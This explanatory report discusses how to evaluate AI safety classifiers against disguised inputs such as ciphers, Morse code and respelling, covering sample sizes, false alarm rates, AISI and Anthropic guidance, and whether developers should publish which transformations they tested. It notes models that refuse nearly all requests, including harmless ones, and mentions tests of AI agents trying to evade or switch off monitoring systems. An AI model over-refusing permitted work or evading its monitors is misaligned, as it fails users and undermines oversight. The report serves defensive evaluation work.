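The taxonomy offers little guidance on stating confidence in results. Its evaluation section calls for standard benchmarks because papers differ in their assumptions and methods, but it doesn't mention sample sizes or margins of error. A detection rate of 95% could come from 19 of 20 prompts, with an exact 95% confidence interval of about 75% to just under 100%, or from 1,900 of 2,000, with an interval of about 94% to 96%.

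The same section recommends measuring a defence's properties together and plotting them against each other. For a detector, the plot could show the detection rate on disguised harmful items against the false alarm rate on disguised harmless ones. For wrong-key typing errors, neither Granite Guardian 3 8B nor Llama Guard 3 8B is better on both measures, so the choice depends on how serious a false alarm is for the operator.

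None of this binds anyone. NIST describes its guidance as voluntary, and the taxonomy has no legal force.

### Stating the requirement before choosing the test

The UK government's AI Security Institute starts from what a safeguard should achieve and not from a list of attacks. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* summarises five recommended steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers the developer has in mind and what it assumes about them.
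2. List the safeguards, including any that keep attackers from getting access at all.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, with outside organisations either gathering it or assessing it.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down why.

Whether a developer needs to test transformed inputs depends on the assumptions it states in the first step. The institute's example requirement is that safeguards must prevent users from carrying out malicious cyber attacks with the model. If the developer assumes attackers will try encodings, it can't support this requirement with results on plain English alone. It can rely on those results if it assumes attackers won't try encodings, but it has to state that assumption, so a reader can object to it.

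The institute accepts several types of evidence, including red-teaming, automated attacks and "static" evaluations on existing collections of prompts. Static evaluations work well for measuring the effect of a transformation, because a tester can run the same prompts with and without it. But the tester needs red-teaming to find the transformation that an attacker would settle on after a week of trying. The institute gives new jailbreaks as a reason to reassess safeguards regularly. A new language model behind the same classifier is another reason.

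The summary doesn't name particular transformations or set a sample size or confidence level. A developer could fill this gap with a measurable requirement. For example, its classifier might have to flag at least 95% of harmful chemistry requests under each of 12 listed transformations, and no more than 1% of harmless chemistry questions in the same forms. By the formula for a perfect score, the developer could support the 95% figure with 59 randomly drawn requests per transformation if the classifier flagged them all. Supporting the 1% limit would take 299 harmless questions per transformation with no false alarms.

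*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, also from the AI Security Institute, gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. All of these documents are recommendations.

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, included a comparison with plain text in version 0.5 of its jailbreak benchmark (2025), which reports the difference between a model's safety scores with and without jailbreaks. That difference is useful for comparing whole systems, but it doesn't measure how much a detector's detection rate falls, because the model's own refusals also affect the score.

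### Anthropic's advice of November 2026

On 13 November 2026, Anthropic published recommendations for building safety evaluations. They mainly cover tests of how language models respond, but several apply directly to tests of disguised inputs.

A model that refuses every question about suicide scores well on a test that counts refusals, but fails people who need support. Anthropic therefore recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones, according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. Llama 3.1 8B's apparent success on text with look-alike letters is misleading for the same reason, since it refused almost everything.

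Anthropic also criticises tests that consist of single prompts, because people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually. According to Business Standard, the company has one AI model play the user and reply to the model being tested, which fails if it gives even one inappropriate response. This is a strict standard, comparable to a worst-case detection rate. A model with a 2% chance of failing at each message, independently of the others, would fail about 18% of ten-message conversations.

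A simulated user that responds to the model's answers is a simple adaptive tester. But a real attacker can also use what they learned in earlier conversations, or practice on another model. Unless the simulated user can do the same, the test covers only adaptation within a conversation.

Another recommendation is to separate observational tests, which show how a model behaves, from causal tests, which show whether a particular change affected that behavior. A detection rate on encoded prompts is observational unless the tester also runs the same prompts in plain form.

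Anthropic recommends reporting statistical uncertainty, documenting the test configuration so that others can repeat the test, and checking AI graders against human experts. Business Standard gives the example of a grader that rates a reply containing harmful information as safe because it also contains a warning. Encoded replies make this problem worse, because a grader that can't read a reply has no basis for grading it. If the code has an exact inverse, testers can avoid this by decoding the replies before grading.

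In the press accounts, the manipulations that concern Anthropic are mostly changes of framing, such as presenting a request as fiction or claiming to have permission. The advice on false alarms, controls and uncertainty applies equally to ciphers and respelling, but a developer could follow it without testing either.

Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, written for researchers applying for grants, suggests as a rough guide at least 100 distinct items for complex tests with several messages and at least 1,000 for simpler tests with one message.

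The grant guidance also considers an evaluation flawed if superficial changes to the prompts shift its scores. That makes sense when the changes are accidental and the aim is a stable measure of one behaviour. But a test of disguised inputs is meant to measure that shift, so a tester who removed items because respelling changed how they were classified would remove evidence of the effect being tested.

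### What published results let a reader check

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), the report released with the model, has separate sections for requests that violate Anthropic's policies and for benign ones. It repeats both with harder requests, then covers ambiguous contexts and conversations with several messages. A report on disguised inputs also needs both harmful and harmless requests in each form.

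*RefusalBench* compares language models' refusals of prompts about biological research. Its public results show how much a single rate can leave out, even when prompts are not transformed. Nine models refused at least 95% of the clearly dangerous prompts, but their refusal rates on benign prompts ranged from 3% for Grok 4.20 to 91% for Kimi K2.6. The difference between the two rates was at least 92 points for Grok and at most 9 for Kimi. The site ranks models by a difference of this kind and gives a 95% confidence interval for each refusal rate. Developers could report results on transformed prompts in the same format.

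Outside testers have an additional problem when a classifier and a language model work together, because an answer may not show which model wrote it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the news site DeepLearning.AI, describes classifiers that screen every prompt to Claude Fable 5 for several sensitive subjects, including cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers flagged prompts instead. Claude Code, one of those apps, records the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer.

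Suppose a tester sends 100 encoded harmful requests through such an app. The classifier flags 70, and Opus 4.8 refuses all of them. Fable 5 receives the other 30 and refuses 10. A tester who reads only the answers would credit Fable 5 with refusing 80%, although it refused only a third of the requests it received. The answers also don't show the classifier's 70% detection rate, so the tester has to search the logs for these figures.

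The classifiers can also change between tests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that soon after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. By the time the article appeared, the same question got a normal answer. One question doesn't measure the false alarm rate, but the change shows why a published result needs a date and, if possible, the classifier's version number.

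*Enmo Safety* (November 2026), which describes a system that oversees a language model from outside, is unusually explicit about how little its test of disguised attacks can establish. It states that the test covered one transformation on two models, and that with 25 items per benchmark, the intervals are wide. If a detector flagged all 25 items in a random sample, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its detection rate would be only 88.7%. The researchers ran each item three times, which reduces the effect of random variation in the answers but doesn't add new items.

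The paper also discloses that two of its 18 comparisons between models with and without the system were statistically significant, without correction for the number of comparisons. If the system had no effect, the usual 5% threshold would still produce two or more significant results about 23% of the time, assuming the comparisons are independent. Readers can calculate this only because the paper gives the total number of comparisons. Similarly, a developer that tests 18 transformations and reports only the two with the best results gives a misleading picture, even if both figures are correct.

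According to Business Standard, an OpenAI publication from October 2026 describes testing monitoring systems on recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by advanced AI agents to evade the systems or switch them off. Such tests simulate an attacker who adapts more closely than a fixed set of ciphers does, but their results depend on how capable the attacking agent is.

### Should developers publish the list of transformations?

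A worst-case detection rate applies only to the transformations in *T*, so readers can't interpret it without knowing what *T* contains. If the list is published, other testers can repeat the test, notice omissions and try the missing transformations. Anthropic's guidance for grant applicants similarly requires evaluators to release enough information for a third party to reproduce the results. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, criticises developers for usually not explaining why their results indicate safety. The post is about tests of dangerous capabilities, but the same criticism applies to a classifier's detection rate reported without a list of the transformations tested.

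The main objection to publishing a list of tested transformations is that it also shows attackers which ones are untested. Vassilev and colleagues note that limiting public information may make attacks harder, though it can also hinder legitimate uses. Suppose a developer has tested 80 of 100 plausible transformations and fixed every weakness it found, and 10 of the other 20 get past the classifier. An attacker who tries all 100 in random order needs about nine attempts on average to find one that works. With the list, the attacker can skip the tested ones and needs about two. How much this helps the attacker depends on the effort each attempt takes.

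Saving seven attempts hardly matters if the attacker can submit thousands of messages automatically. It matters more if the operator closes an account after three suspicious messages, because most attackers without the list would lose the account before they succeeded. Secrecy is therefore most useful when combined with monitoring and limits on access. It is less useful if attackers can practise elsewhere, as in the attacks Vassilev and colleagues describe, which people develop on openly available models and then use on closed systems.

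A developer that reports testing "letter-shift ciphers and Morse code" tells attackers almost nothing new, because NIST has already published the four families and free tools such as Garak and PyRIT help developers test for weaknesses of this kind. The exact prompts that got past its classifier are much more sensitive, and readers don't need them to understand a detection rate.

Publishing the list also makes it easier to train for the test. A developer that knows the list can write a decoder for each encoding on it and score 100%. Users benefit from the better detection of those encodings, but the score no longer indicates how the classifier would handle others. Anthropic's November recommendations suggest new and varied test items to address a related problem, in which test questions end up in a model's training data.

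An outside tester could check whether a developer has trained for the published transformations by dividing the full set at random into a public half and a private half. If a classifier later detects 98% of harmful items under the public transformations and 70% under the private ones, the developer has probably trained for the public ones. But with only five transformations in each half, one difficult cipher could account for much of the gap, so the tester should also record the detection rates for both halves before publishing anything. The outside tester has to keep the private half, because a developer that tests its own classifier knows both halves.

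Outside review is another compromise. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers share their justification with relevant third parties and sees value in publishing it, with redactions if necessary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a precedent from a different area. In it, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined part of a risk report that Anthropic published in February 2026. METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It tried to indicate where its conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. A reviewer of a classifier could similarly check the full list of transformations and publish only the families, the number of items and the rates.

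Developers can also test each other's systems. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their internal safety tests, including jailbreaking tests, on each other's models. Neither company could easily train its models in advance for the other's private tests. But the models were already public, so attackers could already have exploited any weakness the tests found.
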